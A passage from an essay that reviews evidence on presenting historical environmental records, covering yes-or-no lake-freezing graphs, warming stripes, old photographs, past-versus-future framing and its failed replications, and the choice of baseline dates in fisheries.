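A farmer who values the old hedges may see the trend as a loss and a reason to act, while one who thinks they were ugly has no reason to resist their disappearance. A survey experiment on controlling invasive wild pigs in California offers indirect evidence. In a conference draft, DeGolia (2017) reports that messages about what people stood to lose raised support more than messages about what they stood to gain. The results also varied with political party and general concern for the environment. In the published version, *Economic losses or environmental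 gains?*, 73% of all respondents supported the programme, so most may have needed little persuading. The experiment tested descriptions of a policy's benefits, not records of the past, and it can't show that a sense of loss would outweigh the influence of a trend.

Some people also react against a trend. Simons and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of ecosystem service message framing and dynamic social norms*, tested adverts for tropical forest restoration on 1,166 people in the United Kingdom. Adding a dynamic norm message, which describes growing support, backfired. A record of falling support might therefore motivate a few people, but it would be rash to plan a campaign around that.

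A record of decline should have less effect on people who already know about the decline, which may be one reason for the disappointing results with meat. In an earlier study by Aldoh and colleagues, more than 80% of participants already expected people in Britain to eat less meat in future. Young people who don't know about a decline have the most to learn from a record, but they could also be the most easily discouraged by news of the trend.

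What people think others approve of could matter too. Reintgen Kamphuisen and colleagues found that messages worked better when they described both what people do and what they approve of. The young farmer might therefore respond differently if the conservation group could truthfully add that most of her neighbours still admire a well-kept hedge and regret giving theirs up.

A decline that has started to reverse poses less of a problem. In Harbin, a display of the river's fish counts that stopped at the low point in 2000 would show a dying river, and residents might reasonably doubt that it was worth saving. Adding the 2020 figure would show them that the river once held more species and is now recovering.

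## Which kinds of record change people's judgement most?

Whoever presents a record must decide how to show it as well as where it should end. The same loss can be shown as a sloping line or as a series of yes-or-no values, and old photographs might change people's judgement more than either. It may even be better to show people a forecast instead of the past.

### Did the lake freeze?

For much of the 20th century, people in Princeton, New Jersey, skated on Lake Carnegie. Nobody kept an official record of the ice, so Grace Liu, then a student at Princeton University, compiled a record from press reports and interviews. Princeton University (2021) reports that the chance of the ice being thick enough for skating had fallen sharply since 1950, and had more than halved since 2000. Liu told Grist that residents had noticed they skated less but didn't necessarily connect this with climate change.

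In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested whether a record that gives only a yes or no for each winter makes a slow change easier to see. They told participants about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the local lake, then randomly assigned them to see one of two graphs covering 1939 to 2019. One graph showed the town's average winter temperature, and the other showed whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the data so that both graphs had an equally strong trend, as measured by correlation. Participants then rated the impact of climate change on the town from 1 to 10.

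People who saw the lake graph gave an average rating of 7.5, against 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures, according to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. The researchers express the effect as Cohen's d, which compares the gap between two groups with the amount by which individuals differ:

d = (average of lake group − average of temperature group) / standard deviation of the ratings

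Among 799 people, the lake group's average rating was 0.40 standard deviations higher than the temperature group's (effect size d, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the graphs made no difference. The confidence interval corresponds to about 57% to 65%, so the effect is real but modest.

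Grist reports that the effect also held when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures to make the warming plain. It held with real data too, in an experiment with 235 people and five lakes in the northern hemisphere. The average ratings were 7.8 for the freezing records and 6.7 for the temperatures. People who saw the lake graph even thought that the temperature had risen more than people who saw the temperatures did.

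The two graphs differ in subject as well as in form, which makes the result harder to interpret. Participants had just read about the town's skating, and the lake graph showed them the tradition disappearing, whereas the other graph showed them only temperatures. When Princeton's alumni magazine wrote about the Lake Carnegie record, readers responded with memories of moonlit skating and hot chocolate, and a temperature series seems unlikely to have that effect. A graph of the number of days of ice each winter would help to separate the two explanations, because it would still relate to skating but would show an amount instead of a yes or no.

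The participants in the main experiment also had no shifted expectation to correct, because the town was fictional and they had never experienced its winters. The experiment is good evidence about how people read a record when they first see it, but weaker evidence about people who have lived beside a lake for 20 years and think they already know what winter is like there.

### A sudden change that was not sudden

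In a follow-up with 398 people, Liu and colleagues asked whether the pattern in the graph noticeably shifted at some point. Of those who saw the lake graph, 73% said it did, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year. In both groups, people who saw a shift rated the impact of climate change higher. The researchers call the shift an "illusion" because the underlying change was gradual. In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, their own account of the work, they say that emotional connection and the lower mental effort of reading yes-or-no data could also play a part.

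If the lake graph produced higher ratings because it created an illusion of abrupt change, it worked by misleading people. Someone who believes that the winters changed abruptly in 1985 is wrong about the timing, even if she now has a more accurate idea of how much the town has lost. It isn't clear that she does, because a rating from 1 to 10 has no right answer. The higher ratings are an improvement only if the lower ones were too low.

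Rachit Dubey, one of the researchers, told Grist, "We are not hoodwinking people." He argues that both graphs show the same trend. That is fair, but there is more to say in defence of the lake graph. For a skater, the ice either holds or it doesn't, and steady warming can cause that change unevenly. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below 0°C, winters warm by 0.4°C a decade, and individual winters vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 1°C.

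| Year | Expected winter temperature | Chance that the lake freezes |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | −1.6°C | 95% |
| 1960 | −0.8°C | 79% |
| 1980 | 0°C | 50% |
| 2000 | 0.8°C | 21% |
| 2020 | 1.6°C | 5% |

The chance of skating falls by 16 percentage points in the first 20 years and by 29 in the next 20, though the warming does not speed up. A viewer who thinks the chance of skating fell faster in the middle of the period is right, but she would be wrong to think that the drop happened in a single year or that the warming sped up too.

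The table also shows when this kind of record fails. Another 20 years of warming would lower the chance of a freeze from 5% to about 1%, which hardly anyone would notice. A person who judged the climate by the lake would conclude that the warming had stopped.

Presenters also have more freedom with a yes-or-no record, because someone has to decide what counts as a yes. For the fish stock that starts at 100 and falls by 2% a year, a record of whether the stock was above half its original size would switch from yes to no in year 35. With a threshold of a quarter, it would switch in year 69. Either graph would be accurate, so a campaigner could choose the one that placed the apparent collapse during the term of a minister she disliked. The Lake Carnegie record leaves less room for this, since the ice has to be thick enough to hold people. Yes-or-no records seem most defensible when they use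 a threshold that people already care about, such as whether salmon reached a river that year or whether a village well ran dry.

Jennifer Marlon, who studies climate communication at Yale, told Grist that yes-or-no graphics could convey urgency but tend to lose some of the data's complexity. A presenter could restore the detail by showing the temperatures next to the freezing record. But the detail might also dispel the illusion, so it is unclear how much of the extra impact would remain.

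### Compared with no record at all

The lake experiment compared one record with another and had no group that saw neither, so Liu and colleagues can't tell whether the temperature graph raised people's ratings a little or left them unchanged. The Trossachs study did include people who saw no old map. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure action, which they say future work should examine.

The "warming stripes", a graphic by the climate scientist Ed Hawkins, have been tested in this way. Each vertical stripe represents a year since 1850, blue if it was cool and red if it was warm, with deeper colours for more extreme years and usually no labels. Dubey suggested to Grist that his team's findings explain why the graphic resonates with people, since the stripes turn a gradual trend into something close to a yes or no. The stripes are popular and have appeared on public buildings and sports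 kits.

Dawson, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Know Your Stripes*, randomly assigned 315 British adults to see the stripes in blue and red, the stripes in yellow and purple, or no graph. The stripes did not significantly change how much of a threat people thought climate change was, or how they would divide government money between health, crime and the environment. The environment's share was 28% without a graph, 27% with the blue and red stripes and 29% with the yellow and purple ones. The study was too small to detect slight effects, but it would probably have detected an effect on perceived risk as large as the one in the lake experiment.

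People who saw the stripes were less willing to take steps such as flying less or voting for higher fuel taxes. They averaged 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, against 6.2 for people who saw no graph. This finding is weak because it came from an exploratory analysis, and the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to be for a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.057. A regression that controlled for other answers gave a clearer result, but the graph could itself have affected some of those answers, such as perceived risk.

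Dawson and colleagues offer several explanations for the drop, including that people may read red as a signal to stop. Their own figures count against this explanation, because most of the drop came from the version without any red. The average across the seven questions was 5.9 for people who saw blue and red stripes and 5.4 for those who saw yellow and purple. Participants also disliked the yellow and purple version and trusted it less. The researchers also suggest that the stripes drew people's attention to the history of the climate and away from what they could do now. If so, other historical records might have the same problem, but the study doesn't test this.

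People did not learn much from the stripes either. Participants' average estimate of warming since 1850 was 6.8°C, when the real figure is a little over 1°C. Among participants new to the stripes, those who saw them in the study guessed 7.5°C on average, compared with 5.9°C for those who did not. In a second study, Dawson and colleagues tested a version with dates, temperatures and bars of varying height. About 52% of people who saw this graph gave an answer between 0 and 2°C, compared with 26% of those who saw the plain stripes. They also expected less future warming than other participants, which brought them closer to scientists' projections, and they rated their graph more highly than the plain stripes were rated. But they did not differ in how much risk they perceived or how willing they were to act.

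Most of these people had in mind a figure well above the accurate one. In the second study, participants who guessed high were slightly more willing to act, so Dawson and colleagues worried that a more accurate graph might make people less willing. The correlation was only 0.13 and did not appear in the first study, so the risk may be small. But presenters will sometimes have to choose between alarming people and informing them accurately.

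### What old photographs document

Some of the best-known evidence of a shifted baseline comes from a dock in Key West, Florida. From 1956 to 1985, Charles Anderson photographed the largest fish caught by passengers on two companies' day trips, which the crews hung on display boards. In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan (2009) used the boards, whose size had not changed, to work out the length of each fish. She also photographed the same companies' catches in 2007, and measured 1,275 fish in total.

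The average weight of a trophy fish fell from 19.9 kg in the late 1950s to 2.3 kg in 2007. In the early pictures, large groupers made up two-thirds of the weight, and the sharks were nearly two metres long on average. By 2007, 72% of the fish on the boards were snappers, which averaged about 34 cm. Laws now protect two of the largest grouper species, so crews no longer bring them in, but the decline was still significant when McClenachan left out the protected species.

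Photographs can mislead as data if people took them only on good days. According to *Unintended evolutionary consequences of a minimum landing size regulations*, a study of fishers' pictures going back to the 1940s, early pictures may exaggerate the number of large fish because cameras were scarce and fishers saved them for impressive catches. Fish sizes also fell in pictures taken since 2000, so this bias alone doesn't explain the decline. The Key West photographs are less affected because people routinely chose the day's biggest fish for the board at both the start and end of the period.

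Another limitation is that even the early pictures show a reef already changed by fishing. Commercial boats had been catching large groupers off Florida since at least the 1880s, and fishing had reduced the number of sharks in the 1930s and 1940s. A viewer who takes the 1957 photograph for the natural state of the reef has replaced one shifted baseline with an older one. The older baseline is still much better than one from 2007, but she can't tell from the photograph that the reef was once richer.

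McClenachan also read the ticket prices off the advertising in the photographs. After adjusting for inflation, a day's fishing cost between $40 and $48 throughout, and the number of passengers per trip did not fall between 1982 and 2006. She takes this as a sign that anglers' baselines had shifted, since they were paying the same for much smaller fish. She may be right, but anglers may have been paying mostly for a day on the water, in which case we could infer little from the price about what size of fish they considered normal. She says the point needs more analysis.

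All of this evidence concerns the fish. McClenachan was studying the reef, so she did not test how people responded to the photographs.

### What photographs do to viewers

In *Capturing Glaciers* (2023), the historian Dani Inkpen describes how glaciologists largely abandoned repeat photographs, taken from the same spot decades apart, as evidence after the Second World War. They returned to them around the turn of the century to persuade the many people who doubted that the climate was warming. Her view of the result is mixed, partly because such pictures can't show why the ice retreated. Al Gore's book *An Inconvenient Truth* used one of Alaska's Columbia Glacier, which had retreated 10 km between 1980 and 2005. Tad Pfeffer, who had spent years studying that glacier, knew that its retreat also depended on the shape of its bed and stresses in the ice. He worried that critics would use the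 picture to discredit Gore, and some did. Scientists later concluded that warming had set off the retreat after all.

Inkpen also argues that the pictures inspire concern more readily than action. They show a remote place with no people, and they leave out the causes of the warming and what anyone might do about it. This is plausible, and she says that time-lapse pictures of glaciers in a film gave her a new concern for the world's ice. However, she bases her argument on the pictures' history and content. *Witnessing glaciers melt* (2019) is more hopeful about the Extreme Ice Survey, a project that photographs retreating glaciers, and calls its combination of pictures and storytelling effective. That conclusion also comes from analysing the material, and which reading is right depends on the audience.

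The same gap exists for Documerica, one of the few large sets of photographs that a government commissioned partly as a baseline. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, set up the project in the early 1970s, and it produced over 20,000 photographs in five years. *Environmental Amnesia and EPA's Documerica Project* (Salzman, 2025) quotes the writer Gideon Leek, who says one aim was to create a "visual baseline" for judging the agency's efforts. Other aims were to supply the agency with information and to introduce it to the public through art.

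Many of the pictures show smog, dumped cars and discarded pesticide cans, so here the past is worse than the present. Salzman, an environmental lawyer, finds it hard to get across to students how polluted the country used to be, and he thinks the photographs are a simple rebuttal to politicians who attack environmental laws. They would correct expectations in the other direction, by showing people who take clean rivers for granted that someone had to clean them up. But a student who compares today's air with the smog of 1973 might instead decide that the job is done. Salzman offers no evidence on how viewers respond, including which of these reactions is more common.

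A proper test would show some people an old photograph of a place alongside a new one, show others only the new one, and compare their opinions of the place. Nobody seems to have published such a test. An experiment in *Climate visuals* found that photographs of climate impacts increased people's intentions to change their own behaviour, while photographs of solutions made them feel better. The experiment compared photographs of different subjects, so it doesn't show what seeing the past would add.

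The closest test is *Increasing awareness of climate change with immersive virtual reality* (Thoma, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023), in which 142 people followed 220 years of melting on the Aletsch, Switzerland's largest glacier. Some watched one of three virtual-reality versions, which differed in realism. Others watched a video, read a text with images, or read a text alone. Scores on a standard questionnaire about environmental attitudes rose afterwards, but scepticism about climate change and people's sense of connection to nature did not change.

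Every group received the glacier's history, so comparing the groups can't show whether that history changed anyone's mind. Participants also answered the same questions before and after, and could easily have guessed what the researchers hoped for. Thoma and colleagues mention this risk but treat the video and text groups as the safeguard. Those groups help to show whether virtual reality works better than a cheaper medium. It had no significant advantage on any measure, though with about 24 people in each of six groups, a moderate advantage could have gone undetected.

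Researchers are also building more elaborate reconstructions. *Using photorealistic 3D visualization to convey ecosystem restoration to the public* (2025) describes a computer-generated view of the Dutch village of Wemeldinge around 1150, when people lived on low mounds in a salt marsh that the tides still reached. The village now lies behind a dike. The researchers want to counter shifting baseline syndrome by showing residents that their ancestors managed without high dikes, and they expect this to make marsh restoration more acceptable. Their scene includes landmarks that survive, such as the castle mound and the watering hole below the church, which seems a sensible way to make the past feel relevant. The scene would suit a randomised test in which half the residents see the medieval village and half see the present one.

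### The last 60 years or the next 60

Pauly's remedy assumes that people need to know about the past. Binelli and Loveless (2025), in *Environmental actions, support for policy, and information's provision*, had reasons to expect a forecast to influence people more than a record of the past. Much research in economics finds that people's choices depend on what they expect to happen. Protecting the environment usually requires sacrifices now and brings benefits later, so it should appeal more to people who are thinking about the future. One could also argue that the record should have more influence, since a sceptic can dismiss a forecast as the output of a model, while past temperatures are measurements.

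The survey randomly assigned 2,621 American adults to four groups. One group picked their city on an interactive map and learned how its temperature and rainfall had changed over the past 60 years. Another used a similar map to learn how both would change over the next 60 years, and which American town already had a climate like their city's future one. A third group matched the donkey and the elephant to the Democratic and Republican parties, a task meant to get them thinking about party politics. The control group went straight to the questions.

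The researchers then combined people's answers into two scales, each running from 0 to 100. One covered seven personal actions, such as buying an electric car or eating less meat, and counted those that people had taken or planned to take. The other covered support for seven policies. The table shows how far each group differed from the control group, after adjustment for age, party and other characteristics.

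| Shown before the questions | Personal actions | Policy support |
|---|---|---|
| City's next 60 years | +3.5 | +3.9 |
| City's last 60 years | +3.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| Party mascots | +2.7 | +0.3 (not significant) |

(The p-values in the paper's text appear to be standard errors copied from its results table, so the significance here follows the table.)

The forecast had the larger effect on both scales, and Binelli and Loveless conclude that it is the most effective kind of information. But its effect was larger than the historical record's by only 0.6 points on actions and 1.4 on policy. The standard error of a comparison between two groups of this size is roughly 1.3 to 1.4 points, so differences like these could easily arise by chance. Only the forecast raised policy support significantly, but that doesn't mean it raised support significantly more than the historical record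 did. The 95% confidence interval for the historical record's effect on policy support runs from about −0.2 to 5.2, which includes the forecast's 3.9.

Results by party don't show which works better either. The historical record had a larger effect than the forecast on personal actions among Democrats (5.2 points against 3.1), but a smaller one among Republicans (1.5 against 3.6). Each party had around a thousand people spread over four groups, so this reversal is probably mostly noise.

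A more serious doubt comes from the mascot task, in which people matched two animals to two parties. It took about 14 seconds and contained no climate information, but it raised the personal actions score almost as much as 60 years of local climate history did. Perhaps thinking about politics makes people want to look like good citizens. Or perhaps any small task before the questions would have raised the score, in which case the historical record may have added little on this scale. The mascot task did not affect policy support, so the record's 2.5-point effect there, if real, is more likely to come from the climate information. Neither map changed people's opinion of how serious climate change is, possibly because almost 80% had already chosen one of the top two answers.

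Even if the forecast did have a larger effect than the record of the past, the size of the change it showed and the way it was presented might explain most of the difference. An Indianapolis resident shown the past learned that winters had become 2.8°F warmer and 17.1% wetter. One shown the future learned that the city would come to resemble Jonesboro, Arkansas, which is 11.3°F warmer and 52.5% wetter in winter. The second change is about four times as large in degrees, and it comes with the name of a real town, which people can picture more easily than a number. Binelli and Loveless acknowledge both problems in their footnotes and describe their results as the best available estimate of the overall effect of showing people the future instead of the past.

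On this reading, the historical record did notably well. If people responded in proportion to the size of the change, the forecast should have had several times the effect of the historical record, but it had at most about one and a half times the effect. This comparison shouldn't be relied on too heavily, given how well the mascots did. Still, it makes the experiment poor evidence for replacing historical records with forecasts.

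A fairer comparison would keep the size of the change the same. The forecast could cover only as many years as the city takes to warm by another 2.8°F. The historical map could also name a town, telling residents of Indianapolis which place today has the climate their city had 60 years ago. Another group could see both maps, since a presenter doesn't have to choose between them. Someone who has just learned that her winters will be 11.3°F warmer may want to know how much they have already warmed.

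## Is an appeal to the past dismissed as nostalgia?

A sceptic can dismiss even a carefully designed record as nostalgia, a sentimental longing for the past. The sceptic may be claiming that audiences stop listening when they recognise an appeal to the past, which researchers can test. The sceptic may also be arguing that audiences would be right to stop listening, because an earlier state is a poor guide to what anyone should do now. The psychologists who ran the best-known experiments expected nostalgia to persuade people instead, or at least conservatives.

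### The same pictures with different captions

In 2016 Matthew Baldwin and Joris Lammers, of the University of Cologne, reported six studies of how American liberals and conservatives respond to environmental messages. Bownds (2017) describes one of them in *How to market the reality of climate change more effectively*. Participants saw satellite images of a river basin when it was full of water and when it had dried up. The researchers told some people that the images showed how the environment had changed from the past to the present, and told others that they showed how it was expected to change in the future. Conservatives told about past change then expressed more favourable attitudes to protecting the environment than conservatives told about future change. Everyone saw the same images, so the difference must have come from the description.

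Scientific American's *Make Earth Great Again!* describes another of the studies, in which participants divided $0.50 between two fictional charities, one that stressed preventing future damage and one that stressed restoring a healthier Earth. Conservatives gave about $0.30 to the past-focused charity and $0.15 to the other, according to Quartz's *Conservatives can be convinced to fight climate change*. Baldwin and Lammers concluded that comparisons with the past largely closed the gap between conservatives and liberals across the six studies.

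Baldwin's explanation was that conservatives value the past for its own sake. The environmental sociologist Riley Dunlap thought the work was well executed, but told Scientific American he doubted that a change of wording could shift conservatives' views, because scepticism about climate change had become part of their ideology.

Comparing two messages also doesn't show why one works better. Conservatives might respond better to "this river used to be full" than to "this river will dry up" because they are nostalgic or because they distrust forecasts.

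### Larger samples, weaker results

Four teams have since tried to repeat these results. *The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism* (Stanley, Klas and colleagues, 2021) reused 14 pairs of photographs from one of the original studies, each showing a healthy environment and a degraded one, labelled either "past" and "present" or "present" and "future". *Do past-focused environmental messages promote pro-environmentalism to conservatives?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2021) reused a written appeal, which called for action either to return the world to how it was or to secure what it should become. Reid tested messages, images and charities, and added a version that referred to both past and future. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) repeated 26 social science experiments, one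 of them to test a result from Baldwin and Lammers's paper.

| Replication | People | Did the past-focused version do more for conservatives' environmental views? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first attempt | 538 | No |
| Kim and colleagues, second attempt | 541 | No |
| Stanley and colleagues, United States | 535 | On one measure only |
| Stanley and colleagues, United Kingdom | 1,102 | No |
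| Reid | 563 | No effect on general attitudes |
| Holzmeister and colleagues | 999 | No |

These replications tested 4,278 people between them. The original six studies had a little over 1,600, according to Nexus Media News.

The size of Holzmeister and colleagues' sample gives an idea of how strong the original evidence was. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds as large as the original one. Their supplementary notes give a formula for the number of people this requires:

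new sample / original sample = (3.24 / (⅔ × z))²

Here z is the original effect divided by its standard error, so a larger z means stronger evidence. The original study had 200 people and the replication had 999, about five times as many, which implies a z of about 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.03. The original result had only just passed the usual threshold of 0.05, and such results often shrink in larger samples. Across all 26 experiments, the replication effects averaged 45% of the original size.

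FORRT's *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "failed". In Holzmeister and colleagues' project, this meant that the new study found no statistically significant effect in the original direction. A smaller effect could still exist, and they tested only one of the original paper's findings. But Kim and colleagues also used large samples and found no effect, so a large, dependable effect seems unlikely.

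### What the photographs did change

Stanley and colleagues' American study comes closest to supporting the original claim. People at or to the right of the political midpoint were more certain that climate change is happening if they had seen the photographs labelled "past" and "present". But the labels did not change conservatives' responses on any of the other measures, including whether they thought humans cause climate change, would make sacrifices for the environment or supported climate policies. The labels also made no significant difference to whether participants chose to sign a petition acknowledging climate change, one calling it a hoax, or neither.

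In the British study, the effect of the labels again depended on people's politics only for the question of how certain they were about climate change. This time the significant difference was on the far left, where people who saw the past-focused version were less certain than those who saw the future-focused one. Stanley and colleagues describe this as the first evidence of such a message backfiring. The evidence is weak, because only 39 of the 1,102 participants had placed themselves that far left.

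Although the two results look different, in both countries the gap in certainty between left and right was smaller among people who saw the past-focused version. Each study had at least seven outcomes, so one significant result could easily be luck, but luck is a slightly less likely explanation when the same outcome is significant in both studies. Even if the pattern is real, campaigners would not want to close the gap by making the left less certain.

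These studies also give the most direct evidence on nostalgia. In the British study, people who saw the past-focused photographs reported feeling slightly more nostalgic than the others, but on average they did not differ in their attitudes to the environment, support for policies or willingness to make sacrifices. Conservatives were no more nostalgic than liberals in either study. In the American study, people's general tendency to feel nostalgic did not explain why the labels affected conservatives' certainty.

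A simpler explanation fit the results better. The most conservative Americans were more certain that the pictured changes had happened than that they would happen, and this partly accounted for their greater certainty about climate change. Certainty about the pictured changes is so similar to certainty about climate change that the finding may not explain much. Still, it suggests that when pictures of the past persuade sceptics, it is because they show something that has already happened, regardless of how sceptics feel about the past.

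Stanley and colleagues considered whether the original finding no longer held because politics had changed. Baldwin and Lammers collected their data while Barack Obama was president, whereas the American replication took place under Donald Trump, when conservatives might have felt that the past they valued had already been restored. The British result counts against this explanation. Another possibility was that the American study had made people more sceptical by asking them whether humans or nature had caused each change. In the British study, half the participants answered that question and half rated how far the photographs showed the effects of climate change, as in the original study, but the choice of question made no difference.

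### Where a past-focused message still seems to work

The evidence is better on other political topics, though it comes mostly from the same group of researchers. In 2018 Lammers and Baldwin reported that comparisons with an idealised past made conservatives more favourable to gun control, immigration and leniency towards criminals. FORRT's *Past-focused temporal communication overcomes conservatives' resistance to liberal political ideas* records that Parsons and colleagues successfully replicated one study from that paper in 2021. Stanley and colleagues describe another study from the paper, in which the past-focused wording made no difference to participants who had to concentrate on understanding the message before judging it. If that result holds, a past-focused message appeals mainly to people who are not thinking hard about it.

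In *Bridging the Divide*, a dissertation written partly with Baldwin and Lammers, Schulte (2024) found that conservatives objected somewhat less to face masks and vaccination when a message presented these measures as a way back to the past. Participants could remember the past in question, life before the pandemic, unlike people looking at a map from the 1750s.

Reid's results were also partly positive. People who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that covers deference to authority, attachment to tradition and support for harsh punishment, preferred the past-focused appeals and gave more to the past-focused charities. So some people seem to like an environmental message better when it is about the past, without becoming any keener on protecting the environment. That might matter to a charity choosing a slogan, but the version that combined past and future is the safer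 choice because it often did as well or better with people across the political spectrum.

The results may be inconsistent partly because people use a message to guess who sent it. Herberz, Brosch and Hahnel (2023), in *The impact of perceived partisanship on climate policy support*, ran three experiments with 2,012 people. Participants saw a messenger who talked about the past as more conservative than one who talked about the future. Conservatives approved more of the messenger and the message when the wording focused on the past, and liberals approved less. But the wording affected support for policies only when the researchers also stated the messenger's party.

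Liberals in these experiments took talk of the past as a sign that the speaker was on the other side, which may be close to dismissing a message as nostalgia. If so, the same old photograph could get a different response from a conservation group known for its progressive views than from a conservative newspaper. Tailoring messages to conservatives in other ways is not dependable either. A 2026 replication found that presenting environmental appeals in terms of conservative values did not narrow the political divide, according to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*.

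Overall, nostalgia does not reliably help or hurt a message. In the replications, people who received appeals to the past mostly responded like those who received appeals about the future, which suggests that audiences do not routinely dismiss appeals to the past. This evidence is limited because audiences could be ignoring both kinds of appeal equally, and none of these results include a comparison with people who received no appeal. The messages also mostly offered a general picture of better times, with little detail to check, so the results do not show how people would respond to a dated catch record for their own harbour.

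### Good reasons not to go back

Baldwin told Nexus Media News that his materials described "an almost Eden-like version of the planet", with clean forests and little traffic or pollution. He advised communicators to present a very positive past. Many ecologists would object to this. Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, warn that shock at present losses can lead people to imagine "nostalgic pasts", in which landscapes were untouched by humans and could be made so again with the right intervention. They support historical research, and several of them have done it.

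Replacing the imagined past with an accurate record would solve part of the problem, but it would not show that anyone should restore what the record describes. The usual doubt is whether they could. In 2009 the ecologists Richard Hobbs, Eric Higgs and James Harris argued that climate change, introduced species and changes in land use were producing combinations of species and conditions with no historical precedent, which they called novel ecosystems. Where an ecosystem had changed too much to be restored in practice, they wanted managers to consider what it could still provide instead of spending heavily on restoration that would fail.

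Critics thought the concept of a "novel ecosystem" conceded too much. Carolina Murcia and colleagues replied in 2014 that ecologists could not reliably tell when an ecosystem could no longer be restored. An apparent ecological limit may be a shortage of money or political will. They also feared the label would give governments and companies an excuse not to repair damage.

The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Also in 2014, Higgs and colleagues argued that restorers still need history, but should use it less as a template to copy and more as a guide to how a place worked and what it might become. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon to give up on returning an ecosystem to its earlier state. If managers call a degraded forest "novel" too readily, the baseline shifts, because they judge everything they do next against the forest's present state.

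### A baseline without a target

The usual reply to the charge of nostalgia is that a baseline can show how much has been lost without being a target. The environmental writer George Monbiot made this point in his conversation with Pauly for Oceana, saying that recognising a baseline "is itself not a policy" but can inform one. A target also depends on what is possible, what it would cost and what people want, which historical records don't establish.

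Suppose the fish stock that fell from 100 to 13 in a century could now recover to at most 60, because the water has warmed. Aiming for 100 would be futile, but managers who knew only the last 25 years might aim for just 22, the level in year 75. Knowing that the stock was once at 100 would give them a reason to find out how much higher it could go, though they would still need an ecologist to work out the limit of 60.

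Alleway and colleagues describe fisheries where something like this has happened. In eastern Australia, researchers found that people had fished heavily for snapper before scientific records of the stock began. They reconstructed catches for up to 60 years before those records, and the stock assessment now starts earlier and includes historical catch rates. In the Baltic Sea, estimates of cod from before the Second World War, when stocks were larger, showed roughly what a lightly fished stock looks like and gave managers new reference points. Managers could use this information without promising to restore the sea to its 1930s state. Alleway and colleagues do not report whether there are now more fish in these fisheries.

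A baseline can also inform a policy that has no numerical target. Monbiot suggested large marine reserves closed to commercial fishing. Old accounts of abundance give a reason to create them, but nobody has to decide in advance how many cod or sharks they should contain. Pauly was more willing to use the past as a goal. He doubted that anyone could restore the sea as it was before humans arrived, but thought that well-documented stocks from about 120 years ago could serve "at least as aspirational goals".

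The distinction answers the objection that the past is unattainable, but it also makes the record easier to ignore. A minister can accept that the stock was once 100, agree that 100 is out of reach, and still set the target at 22. The historical record would then have corrected his belief about the past without influencing his target. Murcia and colleagues' worry about novel ecosystems applies here too, because someone who doesn't want to pay for restoration has an incentive to say it can't be done.

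### When the past was worse in other ways

Appeals to the past can also sound like calls to bring back its hardships. A coast with more fish may have had poorer fishing families, and an old photograph may show clean air from a time when rivers elsewhere were polluted. Distinguishing a baseline from a target helps a good deal here, because people can choose what to restore. They can want the old number of whales, for example, without wanting the old economy. Pauly told Oceana that whalers working from shore stations in British Columbia killed the local humpback and grey whales until the 1960s. He said that whale-watching there now earns more than whaling ever did, and that the money reaches people all along the coast.

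The good and bad parts of the past are not always easy to separate. If a fish stock was large mainly because people had small boats and no engines, restoring it may mean giving up some of what bigger boats made possible, and a catch record can't show whether that is worth it.

The opposite mistake is to treat every change since the baseline as damage. Alleway and colleagues criticize research on shifting baselines for often assuming a single path of decline in which human influence is always harmful. They add that people sometimes see a recovering species as invasive or too abundant. If nobody alive remembers seals on a beach, the first hundred to return may seem like too many. An old record would help by showing that seals had been there before, though residents and fishers might still have to agree on how many they could live with.

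### The choice of a starting date

Pauly's project to reconstruct the world's fish catches starts in 1950. He chose that year because industrial countries had just been through the Second World War and most others had not yet industrialised their fishing, which gave a useful contrast with what followed. "But ultimately, it will always be an arbitrary decision," he told Oceana.

Separating the baseline from the target doesn't solve this problem, because the size of the loss depends on the baseline date. In year 100, the imaginary fish stock is 87% below its original size, 64% below its year-50 size and 40% below its year-75 size. All three figures are correct, but a campaigner would probably quote the 87% and a fishing company the 40%.

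The starting date matters even more where conditions have both worsened and improved. The river in Harbin has fewer fish species than it did in the 1970s, but more than it did in 2000.

Some dates are easier to defend than others. Monbiot complained to Oceana about people who measure North Sea stocks against 1970 and conclude that they are almost back to their natural state, although by 1970 mechanised boats had been fishing there for over a century. Pauly thought it ludicrous that the United States usually took the 1980s as its baseline for rebuilding fish stocks, since foreign fleets had already overfished its coasts. He considered 1880 more meaningful because the first trawler powered by fossil fuel began fishing around England then. A baseline set just before the suspected cause of a decline helps people judge what that cause did, but it can leave out earlier damage. Monbiot was concerned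 about 1880 because the first Europeans to reach the east coast of North America had described far more marine life.

Data for early dates are also weaker. Alleway and colleagues report that H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official, asked fishers in 1903 whether the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or falling off. Opinion changed steadily from the youngest fishers to the oldest, and Dannevig took this as a clear sign that the supply was declining. Even a record that began with his survey would have started partway through the decline, and fishers' opinions can't show how many cod there were before the decline began.

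Errors in a data series can make the problem worse. Pauly told Oceana that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization corrects its global catch records for missing data in the present but not in the past. As a result, the total catch seems stable when it is falling sharply. Moving the baseline to an earlier year would not correct this, because the early figures are too low.

Presenters can limit the problem by showing the whole series, explaining why it starts where it does, and checking whether another start date would change the conclusion. If every plausible date shows a large decline, the choice of date mainly affects the size of the reported decline. Setting the date in law makes it harder to change but no less arbitrary.

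### Whose past is it?

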